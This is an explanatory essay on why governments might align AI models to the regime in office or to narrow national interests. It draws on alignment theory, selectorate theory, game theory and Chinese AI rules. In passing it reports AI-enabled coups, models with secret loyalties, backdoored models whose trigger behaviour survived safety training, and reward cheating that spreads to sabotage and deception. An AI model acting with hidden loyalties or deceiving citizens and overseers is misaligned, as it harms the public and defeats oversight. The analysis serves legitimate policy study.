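# State incentives to align AI with the government's own interest, and the risk of AI that serves a narrow national interest

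## Alignment, the national interest and the ways a government can shape a model

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system act on the goals or values that someone intends it to have. Most of that work now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text and generate new text. Companies build nearly all of these models and make most of the choices about how they behave, but governments have begun to make some of those choices too. Governments fund alignment research, regulate models and buy them. Some also want "sovereign AI", meaning systems built, run or controlled within their own jurisdiction, though the definition differs by country.

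A government that shapes a model must decide, openly or not, whose interest the model will serve. The regime interest is whatever helps the people now in government stay in power, while the national interest is whatever benefits the country as a whole, as distinct from its government and from other countries. A policy that raises incomes may serve both, but the two interests can diverge, and developers can build a model to favour either. Regime-serving alignment makes a model favour the government in office, while nation-serving alignment makes it favour one country's advantage over the interests of people elsewhere.

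### What a model is aligned to

The word "alignment" does not specify what a system is aligned with. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines it as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. The paper takes the term "principal" from economics, where it means someone who delegates work to another, and applies it to the person or body whose instructions or interests an AI system exists to serve. On this account, ChatGPT's principal is its developer, OpenAI, and not the user. OpenAI and the user usually want the same thing, but not when the user asks for something OpenAI forbids.

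Alignment research is often vague about which values a model should have. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes researchers who fall back on values that come with their datasets and tests, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Governments also fund this research. Britain, for example, does so through a £15 million Alignment Project at its AI Security Institute.

An invented example illustrates the choice of what to align a model with. A finance ministry uses a language model to check economic statistics. The official figure for last year's economic growth is 3 per cent, but the model compares it with tax receipts, freight and electricity use and finds that growth was close to zero. An election is near, and the ministry is negotiating a foreign loan.

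*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things a system could be aligned with. The simplest is instructions. If a minister types "write a press release confirming 3 per cent growth", the model writes it. Literal obedience can go wrong even when nobody means harm. Gabriel's example is a program that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling for points without ever finishing the race. Researchers therefore mostly try to align systems with expressed intentions, or what the person means by the instruction. But even a clear intention can be misinformed or harmful, such as a minister's intention to mislead voters.

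He argues that revealed preferences, which a system infers from behaviour, are no better, because people want things that hurt them, some want to hurt others, and people who have had little learn to ask for little. The last objection applies to any government that defends its model by pointing to contented citizens, since they may have adjusted to what they were allowed to know. Using informed preferences, those a person would have if rational and fully informed, corrects mistakes but not bad aims. The minister, for example, already knows that growth was near zero and still prefers the false figure.

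The remaining targets are interests and values. Gabriel finds fairly wide agreement on what is good for people, such as health, security and education, but people aren't necessarily entitled to everything that is in their interest. It could likewise be wrong to serve a group's interest by scapegoating an innocent person, even if this would prevent violence. A system aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society", which leaves open who should define it. Gabriel rejects outright the idea that whoever happens to govern a territory thereby acquires the right to decide how AI is used there, and looks instead for fair procedures for choosing principles.

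*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares the step from following instructions to serving interests with the difference between two kinds of elected representative: the delegate, who does what voters say, and the trustee, who does what he judges best for them. A trustee can refuse a foolish order, but he can also decide that citizens are better off not knowing the growth figure.

### The bad principal problem

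Even if the ministry's model does exactly what the minister wants, it can still be misused. Guest and his co-authors call this the "bad principal problem": better alignment helps a principal who wants to misuse a system. Their example is a totalitarian government that entrenches its power by using aligned systems for mass surveillance. Alignment makes the system more useful to such a government and less likely to cause an accident that hurts it. Guest and colleagues allow that misuse could reasonably include the acts of a principal who tries to behave ethically and legally but gets it wrong. That would cover a minister who sincerely believes that the true figure would start a bank run.

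*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) applies this argument to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI superior to humans in virtually all intellectual work. Such a system may seek power for itself if it does not share its makers' goals, but if it does share them, it would give a few people more power than any earlier technology has given anyone. A would-be dictator would need an aligned system, because one that ignored the dictator's plan could not be used to carry it out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the size of this tradeoff depends on the alignment technique, and that some techniques could in principle avoid adding to the risk of misuse. The growth figure does not depend on AI this powerful, and they think the same tradeoff may exist for current systems, with less at stake.

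The methods used to align current language models can also be used to censor them. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, call these methods "purpose-agnostic" because the training that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a historical event. Gabriel is a little more doubtful that the methods are neutral. He suspects that reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, is better suited to moral theories that add up benefits than to theories built on rights. If he is right, it may be easier to train a model to keep the public calm than to train it to respect each citizen's claim not to be deceived.

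Not every official requirement is an abuse. Societies disagree in good faith about where free speech ends and hate speech begins, and Ball and Hackemann reserve the word "misuse" for violations of internationally recognised human rights and for uses that serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest this. Hiding the growth figure to win an election fits the second description, but hiding it to prevent a bank run is harder to classify.

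### Four possible beneficiaries

Existing schemes treat the nation as a single level. Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, distinguish individual, organisational, national and global alignment. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, place national values below universal values, which constrain them, and above the values of particular organisations. This is a sensible way to sort principles, but it obscures differences between a nation's leaders and its citizens. Hou and Green observe that leaders often share the cultural values of most citizens, "though not always", and warn that methods that merely align a population with its government will strengthen oppressive autocracies.

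It helps to separate four beneficiaries: the government in office, the nation's people, the state's lasting institutions and law, and people everywhere. "Loyalty" to one of them here means a pattern of answers. Here is how the ministry's model would answer under each loyalty if four different people asked whether the growth figure is right.

| Loyalty to | The minister | Parliament | The public | A foreign lender |
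|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government in office | It is false; here is how to defend it | The official figure stands | The official figure stands | The official figure stands |
| The nation's people | It is false; correct it | It is false | It is false | As little as possible, to keep borrowing cheap |
| The state's institutions and law | It is false; the law sets out who must correct it | It is false, if the committee has the right to ask | Whatever the law on official statistics lets the model disclose | Whatever the law and the loan agreement require |
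| People everywhere | It is false | It is false | It is false | It is false |

In every row, the model tells the minister that the figure is false, and the rows differ only in what advice, if any, it adds. A ministry that checked only whether the model told its own officials the truth could not tell whose interests the model served. Parliament's question identifies a regime-serving model, and the lender's question distinguishes a nation-serving model from one that gives equal weight to the lender's own savers, who would bear the loss if the loan failed.

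The second row, nation-serving alignment, is unstable because a model cannot tell a whole population something and hide it from one lender's analyst. The developer must either let the lender find out or withhold the information from the public for the public's own good. If the developer withholds it, the model gives the same answers as in the first row, whatever the developer's motive.

Everything in the third row depends on the content of the law. Legal alignment means designing AI systems to follow law and legal principles as well as instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) offers a version based on the law on human agents, in which a system owes its principal loyalty except where that would mean breaking the law. This protects parliament in a country with an independent statistics office, but it protects the minister if the law makes economic data a state secret. Legal alignment differs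 most from what some writers call singular loyalty, an AI system's obedience to one leader or small group above law and institutions, because even a harsh legal code can forbid the leader to deceive certain people.

The fourth row looks the most honest, but it raises a problem of legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes whether a system pursues the right objectives from whether anyone authorised it to exercise power over the public. Voters can remove an elected minister, but not a model that sends the true figure to a foreign lender because of its developer's view of what humanity is owed. An elected government therefore has a claim to direct the systems it uses, though that claim does not by itself entitle it to have them deceive the parliament that supervises it.

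### Why "national interest" does not settle the matter

The political scientist Arnold Wolfers (1952) found in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* that "national interest" has very little meaning beyond indicating that a policy puts the demands of the nation above those of individuals, groups within the nation or mankind. He examined that phrase and "national security" at a time when American writers were urging their government to use both as guides to foreign policy. An official might use the same phrases to say what a model should serve.

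Within a generation, Americans had also come to invoke the national interest against different opponents. During the Depression, these were powerful economic groups at home. By 1952, they were people suspected of putting mankind first, and the phrase had become nearly a synonym for national security. In the growth-figure case, a minister who hides the number to help his party violates the national interest in the older sense, while anyone who would tell the lender violates it in the newer sense.

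"National security" is less exact than it sounds. Wolfers defines it objectively as the absence of threats to values a nation has already acquired, and subjectively as the absence of fear that someone will attack them. Someone still has to decide at least four things. The first is which values to protect, since nations have defended foreign investments and special privileges as well as their independence. The second is how much security is enough, and the third is how to seek it, since arms and conciliation can both be security policies. The fourth is what to give up, since each addition to security means giving up something else that people value. Arming can even defeat its purpose when neighbours see it as a threat and arm in turn.

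So the minister can argue on national security grounds that disclosing the true figure would sink the currency and embolden a rival, and Parliament can argue on the same grounds that a state is weaker when it hides its own economic condition. Wolfers thought the phrase "national security" had meaning, and he accepted that a nation has a right to protect what legitimately belongs to it, but he asked speakers to specify the degree of security and the means. If a model is told only to "protect national security", whoever interprets the phrase in training or in use decides both.

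### How "safe" can change its meaning

The word "safe" matters more in AI policy than either of those phrases, and its meaning can shift in the same way. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harm to "individuals, environments, or institutions". Including institutions is reasonable, because people get hurt when hospitals and payment systems fail, but the term also covers a finance ministry. The meaning of "safe" can then move from "does not harm people" to "does not harm the institutions people rely on", then to "does not weaken trust in those institutions", and finally to "does not threaten the state". Each step is small, but by the last one the true growth figure counts as unsafe output. Ball and Hackemann describe the legal version, in which a state that already bans harmful content widens what counts as harmful, possibly on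 the pretext of national security.

Language can make this drift easier. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) lists AI safety, AI security, cybersecurity and several engineering terms that use it. English has separate words for the two, but institutions still switch from one to the other. The British government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more stress on national security and criminal misuse. The renaming is evidence only of a change in emphasis, since protecting people from criminals also serves the public.

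Safety engineers also object to how AI developers use the word "safety". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) uses the term "safety revisionism" for developers' departure from the word's older meaning in critical systems, including military ones, where safety depends on properties such as reliability and robustness. By that older standard, a model that reports a figure its own checks have shown to be false is faulty, even if the figure keeps the public calm.

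### Where a government can act on a model

States seldom develop leading models themselves, as Ball and Hackemann note, and mostly work through the companies that do. A government can act at six main points.

- Training text: in pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from a very large body of text, and a government can have material removed from it or added to it. This costs the most and goes deepest, because a model cannot repeat what it never met unless someone supplies it later.
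- Post-training: this later training shapes how the model answers, including what it refuses, and a government can demand official guidelines or a list of questions to decline. It needs less computing power than pretraining, and others can partly train the changes away.
- The model specification: this is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave, which some developers call a constitution. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) points out that intelligence gathering or weapons research may conflict with a specification that protects privacy and forbids help with severe harm, so a government may want different terms.
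- Service-layer filters: software around a model can block or delete questions or answers without changing the model. Filters are cheap and quick to alter, but they do not bind someone who runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, on a separate computer.
- Licensing: a government can allow only approved models on its market. A developer that finds separate versions too costly may then apply the strictest country's rules to users everywhere.
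- Purchasing: a government can write its requirements into contracts, as some already do with demands that a model be reliable and that officials keep control of it. A large enough customer may influence the version that everyone else gets.

These methods are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose a citizen asks the ministry's model about economic growth and gets no answer. Its training text may have lacked independent estimates, its post-training may have taught it to decline, or a filter may have deleted a correct reply. The refusal rate, the share of test questions that a model declines to answer, would be the same in all three cases, so finding the cause requires access to the training data, the model or the software around it.

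## Why a government would want an AI aligned to itself: the theory

Whichever way a government shapes a model, it spends money, annoys users or gets into trouble with companies, so it must expect something in return. Political scientists and AI researchers have suggested three main benefits: a better chance of staying in office, an advantage over rival states, and the freedom officials gain when they treat a model as a matter of national security. Each suggestion depends on premises that could be false, and some concern AI systems that don't exist yet.

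### Rulers and their supporters

Selectorate theory explains what governments do by looking at whose support a leader needs to stay in office. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest group within the selectorate whose support the leader needs. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and electoral rules determine the winning coalition. In a single-party state, the selectorate may be the party's members, and the winning coalition is often a small group of powerful people.

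The leader has a budget to spend on public goods, which benefit everyone, and private goods, which go only to chosen supporters, and she keeps whatever she does not spend. Transparency, the rule of law and national security count as public goods, while bribes, monopolies and patronage count as private ones. A challenger then offers a different division of the budget. He replaces the leader if he draws away enough of her coalition and can assemble a winning coalition of his own.

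Suppose the leader has $1,000, and spending it all on a public good would give everyone in the country a benefit worth $20. If she needs only ten supporters, she can pay them $100 each, and they will prefer the money. But if she needs a hundred, she can pay them only $10 each, so they will prefer the public good. With fifty supporters, each would get $20 either way.

The size of the selectorate matters because a supporter who defects cannot be sure of a place in the challenger's coalition. In the model, his chance of getting one is W/S. If the coalition has ten places, that chance is one in ten with a selectorate of 100 and one in a thousand with a selectorate of 10,000. In the larger selectorate, he will probably stay loyal even if the leader gives him little. Leaders therefore do best with a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate.

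The theory long predates chatbots, but it implies two ways AI could help a leader. First, AI could reduce the number of people whose cooperation she needs. If machines did the work of ninety of the hundred essential supporters in the example above, the theory predicts that she would stop providing the public good and pay the remaining ten instead. Second, AI could hide the challenger's offer. The theory assumes that people can compare what the two candidates propose, which they can't do if the AI systems they consult describe only one proposal or misreport the leader's record. A challenger who promises to revive the economy gains little if every chatbot says it is already growing at 3 per cent. Existing language models are capable enough to hide an offer, but replacing supporters would require much more capable AI.

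The statistical evidence for the theory is weaker than its logic. The theory's developers tested it on data from many countries in a 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*, and concluded that coalition size predicted government behaviour better than democracy did. Countries with large coalitions tend to be democracies, so a fair test has to hold democracy constant. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the book's method assigned all the variation the two share to coalition size, which biased the results as much as leaving democracy out. When they re-estimated 70 of the reported effects, 28 lost statistical significance and 5 reversed direction. They also found that the book's estimate of the largest coalitions' effect on life expectancy, a gain of nearly 13.5 years, was more than four times too large.

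*The Logic of Political Survival* also measured W and W/S in ways that gave them a correlation of 0.99, so the data cannot separate the effect of a small coalition from the effect of replaceable supporters. A later article, *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, questions whether the theory's two main concepts are useful at all in autocracies where formal institutions for changing leaders are missing or unimportant.

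This weakens the prediction that a leader who needs fewer supporters will govern worse, though it doesn't refute the idea that leaders need supporters. If democratic laws and habits have their own effect on how leaders govern, which Clarke and Stone's results allow, an elected leader with loyal AI would not automatically begin to govern like an autocrat.

### Machines in place of supporters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies advanced AI, argues that AI could remove the need for supporters altogether. The argument has four premises:

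1. Even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers provide force, civil servants carry out decisions and workers produce wealth, and any of them can refuse.
2. AI that surpasses the best human experts, and can also control robots, could do this work instead.
3. Developers could give such AI a singular loyalty to one person or a small group.
4. Leaders would push for loyal systems, and their existing authority gives them a reasonable chance of getting them.

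History supports the claim about dependence. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. But a ruler may not have to replace a whole army to escape this constraint. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power if they could stop other forces from intervening.

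The premise about capability is the most speculative. Forethought said in its April 2025 report that the danger depends on AI far more advanced than what existed then, and on governments and armies using it. Anyone who doubts that machines will replace soldiers and officials within the next few decades can reject the conclusion without disputing the other premises.

Forethought expects strong pressure to make government systems obey the law, so loyalty to a leader would not be the default either. It worries about the gaps that pressure leaves. In one of its scenarios, an army buys robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The robots learn to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. Even careful designers would find some cases hard, such as a constitutional crisis in which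 authorities disagree about what the law requires.

The premise about motive is the easiest to accept. A head of state who wants decisions carried out quickly has a reason to prefer obedient AI systems, even if he never considers a coup. He may also have a respectable argument for them, since many heads of state formally command the armed forces.

### Governments that need their citizens less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone tries to seize power. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, staff the army and obey most laws without being forced to. This need has given governments a reason to fund schools and extend political rights, and even a totalitarian state needs people to run its security forces.

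The main analogy is with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. Citizens who aren't taxed take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. If AI systems eventually produce much of a country's wealth, the government could live on taxes from AI profits instead. Automated police and soldiers would also be less likely to refuse orders than human ones, and the government could use better surveillance to stop protests before they grew. Elections might continue, but politicians would have less reason to give voters what they want.

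This argument also helps explain why a government might accept the economic cost of misinforming people. If firms believe that the economy is growing at 3 per cent when it is barely growing, they will hire and invest too much, and some will fail. The government will share the loss if it depends on their taxes, but will lose little if it depends on a few data centres for revenue instead.

The analogy with oil has limits. AI profits come from companies that need engineers, chips and electricity, and a government that lives on their taxes will depend on them instead of on its citizens. That could make the companies powerful without making the ruler secure. Oil doesn't always make governments less accountable either. Forethought, which uses the same analogy, says only that this "often" happens in resource-rich countries, and Norway, a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. The argument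 depends mainly on whether elections alone can keep a government responsive once citizens have lost their economic importance. Kulveit and colleagues think that voting would lose much of its force too, but the oil states only illustrate this possibility without testing it.

On this account, a government has another reason to choose AI systems over human officials. Officials can form their own power bases, take bribes or object on principle, and AI systems do none of these things if the government can control them.

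### A small calculation

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the survival motive. Suppose a ruler has a 0.80 chance of staying in office, and loyal AI would raise it to 0.90. Staying in office is worth 100 to the ruler and losing it is worth 0. The AI also brings expense, public anger and trouble with companies, for a combined loss of 6. The ruler's expected value is then 0.80 × 100 = 80 without the AI and 0.90 × 100 − 6 = 84 with it, a gain of 4.

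The gain disappears if the cost reaches 10, if the AI raises the chance of survival by only 6 percentage points, or if office is worth only 60. In general, a government gains from loyal AI when the increase in its chance of survival, multiplied by the value of office, exceeds the cost.

| Case | Without loyal AI | With loyal AI, after costs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80 | 84 | +4 |
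| The cost rises to 12 | 80 | 78 | −2 |
| The ruler already has a 0.97 chance of staying, and AI makes it certain | 97 | 94 | −3 |
| The ruler has fewer supporters to pay, so office is worth 110 with AI | 80 | 93 | +13 |
| A rival who takes over inherits the AI and does harm worth 50 to the old ruler | 80 | 79 | −1 |

A ruler who is already safe in office has little to gain from AI aligned to the government, so the calculation gives no reason to expect the most secure autocrats to want it most. The gain is largest under selectorate theory, which counts whatever the leader does not have to spend on others as part of the value of office. AI that replaces supporters makes office both safer and more profitable.

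The last row shows a reason for restraint. A loyal AI endangers the ruler if it passes to the next government, and in this example he is better off without it once the expected harm from a hostile successor exceeds 40. Forethought similarly argues that even powerful leaders should want protection against AI-enabled coups, as long as they don't know who will be in a position to carry one out. The argument is strongest where power regularly changes hands. It applies much less to a ruler who expects the AI to be loyal to him personally, since his successor could not use it.

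### Rivalry between states

A government with no worries about re-election might still want a model that favours its country. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that because no authority stands above states to protect them, they look after their own strength and try not to fall behind, even if they have no wish to dominate anyone. It argues that AI raises the stakes by turning capital into labour, since a country with enough advanced chips could run the equivalent of a large skilled workforce. A state that alone controlled AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks might threaten the survival of the others. The paper predicts that even without such a monopoly, successful use of AI will help determine national strength, so states will adopt it to remain competitive.

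This argument supports having powerful AI and keeping control of it, but it does not imply that the AI must mislead foreigners. A country could grow rich and well defended with models that answer everyone honestly. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) go further and expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. They add that states that put less weight on power will probably lose influence to those that put more. If they are right, AI that serves national interests could spread even if most governments would rather do without it.

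A simple game between two countries, A and B, shows why. Each country uses the other's models and chooses how to align its own. A model with shared alignment treats foreign and domestic users alike, while one with nation-serving alignment slants its answers to foreign users, as in the foreign lender's case. The payoffs below are invented, and A's comes first in each pair.

| | B chooses shared | B chooses nation-serving |
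|---|---|---|
| A chooses shared | 9, 9 | 0, 12 |
| A chooses nation-serving | 12, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B chooses shared alignment, A gets 12 by choosing nation-serving alignment and exploiting B's trust, or 9 by choosing shared alignment too. If B chooses nation-serving alignment, A gets 3 by doing the same and 0 by choosing shared alignment. A therefore does better with nation-serving alignment whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 3 when they could have had 9, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

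The payoff for exploiting an honest partner has to change. Suppose experts in the other country have a two-thirds chance of catching a slanted model before it benefits the country that made it, and if they catch it, they slant their own in response. The country that cheats then gets 12 one time in three and 3 otherwise, for an average of 6, while the honest country averages 2.

| | B chooses shared | B chooses nation-serving |
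|---|---|---|
| A chooses shared | 9, 9 | 2, 6 |
| A chooses nation-serving | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

Now neither country gains by abandoning shared alignment while the other keeps to it, because it would get 6 instead of 9. With these payoffs, this holds when the chance of detection exceeds one third. But mutual nation-serving alignment is also stable, since a country that expects the other to choose it gets 3 by doing the same and 2 by choosing shared alignment. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each country should choose shared alignment if it thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that the other will.

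Expectations therefore matter a great deal, and public talk of a race can make them worse. Rendall and colleagues cite President Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a US congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. They judge that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, and warn that American policy based on the assumption of a race could provoke one. This is a security dilemma, the same problem that Wolfers saw in arming.

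Detection may also be difficult. Planes and missiles can be counted, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong. A slanted answer is even harder to recognise, because it may look like a mistake or a difference of opinion.

Repeated dealings can encourage restraint if cheating is discovered later. In the first table, a country that cheats a trusting partner gains 3 once, then loses 6 in every later year if the partner stops trusting it. Restraint is then the better choice if the government values next year's results at more than a third of this year's. A leader who expects to lose office soon may value them less than that, and could sacrifice the country's long-term interest for a success before the election. The game treats each country as a single player, so it leaves out any difference between the nation's payoffs and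 those of the person choosing.

A common danger does not guarantee restraint either. Suppose both countries aligned AI to themselves, and this fed a race so careless that both lost control of their systems. The payoff of 3 in the first table would fall to −10, but a country that expected its rival to hold back would still prefer to cheat and get 12. The game would become chicken, in which each side hopes the other will give way. Restraint becomes stable only if racing is dangerous even when the rival holds back. Hendrycks and colleagues think it is, because a state that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone, including itself.

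They also describe a deterrent, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. In the game, sabotage lowers the reward for racing alone. Rendall and colleagues are unsure that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's programme, and attacking a nuclear-armed rival by other means would be dangerous. The threat would be even less believable against a country whose chatbot merely gave foreigners slanted advice, so although it might deter a bid for dominance, it would not stop governments from aligning ordinary AI with their national interests.

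### Treating a model as a security matter

Officials can describe AI as a threat before any rival attacks. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of how such descriptions work, a process they call securitisation, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with enough standing claims that a problem threatens the survival of something valuable, such as a state, a nation or a way of life, and that ordinary procedures are too slow to deal with it. The attempt succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts the claim, and that audience then tolerates measures it would otherwise reject.

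As with the word "safe", much depends on what officials say needs protection. If they claim that a model endangers national unity, they can treat its account of a protest as a threat. They may be sincere, and the threat may even be real. Securitisation theory describes how claims of danger gain acceptance, not whether they are true. But such a claim lets a government argue for regime-serving alignment without saying that it wants help staying in office.

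In a related argument about safety standards, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* distinguishes risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will put up with, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. The paper draws much of its historical account from Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and let public institutions decide which are acceptable. He also observed that autocracies and military organisations give too much weight to risks to society as a whole, in order to preserve the regime, while democracies also consider what happens to each individual.

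The two ways of counting can give very different results. Suppose one security model wrongly sends one person to prison for a year, and another wrongly detains 365 people for a day each. A government that only adds up the days would count these errors as equal. On Starr's individual scale, the year in prison is worse, because each additional day of harm to the same person counts for more than the last. A model that an autocratic government calls acceptably safe could therefore do great harm to a few people.

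According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, talk of an AI arms race with China is pushing American standards in an autocratic direction. The paper mainly blames AI companies and some AI safety organisations, which it accuses of using the supposed race and speculative dangers to justify rapid military adoption of AI. On this account, a company can be the one telling the government that a threat exists. Rapid adoption could reduce security, because unreliable systems give adversaries more weaknesses to exploit.

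In its AI strategy of January 2026, the US Department of Defense accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, quotes this line. Urgency has clearly changed how much risk the department says it will tolerate. The department's judgement may still be right, and CNAS itself calls the urgency appropriate.

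Treating a technology as a security matter does not always lower the standards applied to it. Starr, working during a nuclear arms race, still recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Hendrycks and colleagues use national security to argue for tighter control of chips and of the trained parameters of powerful models. A government can make AI harder for outsiders to obtain while making it easier for its own forces to adopt.

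### Costs to the government itself

A ruler who misinforms the public may end up misinformed too. The minister who publishes the false growth figure can keep a private model with the true one, but the rest of the government may use the public version. A tax official will plan for 3 per cent growth, and a journalist who might have exposed the problem will not know where to look. Later models will learn from reports that repeat the figure. In the calculation above, loyal AI stops being worthwhile once such mistakes push the ruler's chance of staying in office below 0.86. But a private AI adviser might also leave the ruler better informed, because officials in autocracies often hide bad news out of fear.

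The ruler also has to trust whoever built the system. Forethought warns that the leaders of an AI project could give a model a secret loyalty to themselves, which would be hard for a government to detect. CNAS describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared, then harmfully. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. A ruler's tests might likewise fail to reveal that an apparently loyal model was loyal to someone else.

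Selectorate theory suggests that a ruler who depends on AI specialists may have to give them more to keep their loyalty. Suppose a ruler who once needed ten officers from a pool of 10,000 now needs five AI specialists from a pool of twenty. The coalition is smaller, but its share of the selectorate (W/S) has risen from 0.001 to 0.25. The specialists are harder to replace and have a good chance of a place under the next ruler, so they can demand more. Forethought argues that AI could eventually replace them as well. Until then, a ruler with loyal AI may still depend on other people, with specialists taking the place of officers.

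Distorting a model might also make it worse in other ways. CNAS reports that models that learn to cheat on one kind of training task can become more prone to sabotage and deception elsewhere. Teaching a model to mislead citizens might likewise teach it to mislead the government's own officials, but evidence about cheating on tasks does not show that political distortion has this effect. A developer might avoid this risk by adding a service-layer filter instead of changing the model.

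The commercial cost of a national bias depends on whether customers can detect it. A bank has little reason to buy a model that favours another country's borrowers, and one exposed case might make it suspicious of every model from that country. A developer could sell a separate version abroad, at extra expense, but would have to persuade buyers that the two were really separate. Many customers may not care about a political bias that never affects their work. For example, a firm that wants help with its accounts can use a model that refuses to discuss a foreign leader.

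Armed forces have the strongest practical reason to want honest systems. In 1991, a software error stopped a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an incoming missile, and 28 American soldiers died. In 2003, Patriot systems shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. CNAS cites both cases and argues that many military uses leave almost no room for unreliable AI. A model that has learned the wrong goal can pass its tests and then fail under new conditions, and making it more capable may only make it better at pursuing that goal. The paper gives the example of a game-playing program that always found a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the program still went to the right-hand end.

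A military model could make a similar mistake if its training rewarded reports that agreed with the official view. It would learn to agree instead of assessing the evidence, and this would show only when the government was wrong about an enemy. CNAS also notes that military work sometimes requires secrecy and deception, so developers have to allow them in authorised cases without encouraging them elsewhere. It expects alignment to become the main limit on military use as AI grows more capable.

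But a reliable AI need not be loyal to the public. An army may insist on accurate targeting and honest intelligence while accepting a system that obeys the head of state in all circumstances. Military requirements therefore discourage a government from distorting the information its commanders receive, but do little to discourage it from building an AI that is loyal only to the head of state.

### What theory cannot show

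These arguments identify possible motives, and several motives can produce the same policy. A government that requires models to support "social stability" may want to stay in office, resist foreign propaganda, prevent violence, or all three. The worked examples don't help distinguish between these motives, because their results depend on made-up numbers. Theory also can't establish that a developer will obey an official rule, or that training will have the effect the government intended.

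The theory suggests what to look for. If survival in office is the main motive, we should expect restrictions to concentrate on leaders, elections, protests and official failures, and officials to get franker answers than the public. Restrictions might also tighten when the government is in trouble, because an insecure ruler has more to gain from them. If rivalry with other countries matters more, the clearest differences should be between the answers domestic and foreign users get on subjects where their countries' interests conflict. If the government relies heavily on the security label, we should expect it to seek exemptions from courts, parliamentary oversight or normal testing.

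Even these signs can mislead. A ban on insulting the head of state might come from an old law that officials apply to every new medium, without thinking about AI in particular. A model can also favour a government that never sought this, because most of its training text in that country's language came from newspapers that favoured the government.

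## What governments have written into law, standards and purchasing rules

China, Russia, the United States and the European Union have all published official texts on what they expect of AI models. A government's motives are hard to infer from such texts, but anyone can check what they protect, who defines it, which models they cover, how the testing works and what happens to a developer whose model fails. A Chinese developer may be unable to offer its chatbot to the public, while a Russian one misses out on state support, an American one can lose a federal contract, and a European one risks a fine.

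### China: the measures and the standard

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. In the translation in AGORA, Article 4 requires providers to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values". These are twelve official ideals, including freedom, equality, the rule of law and patriotism, so an engineer cannot tell from the phrase alone which answers to train a model to give.

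Two later documents give the engineer more guidance. In February 2024, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards released a technical document, TC260-003. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published it in English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The authorities then turned most of it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, issued on 25 April 2025 and effective from 1 November 2025. CSET's English version is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The organisations that drafted the standard include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, several universities, and developers such as Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, whose own services are now tested against it.

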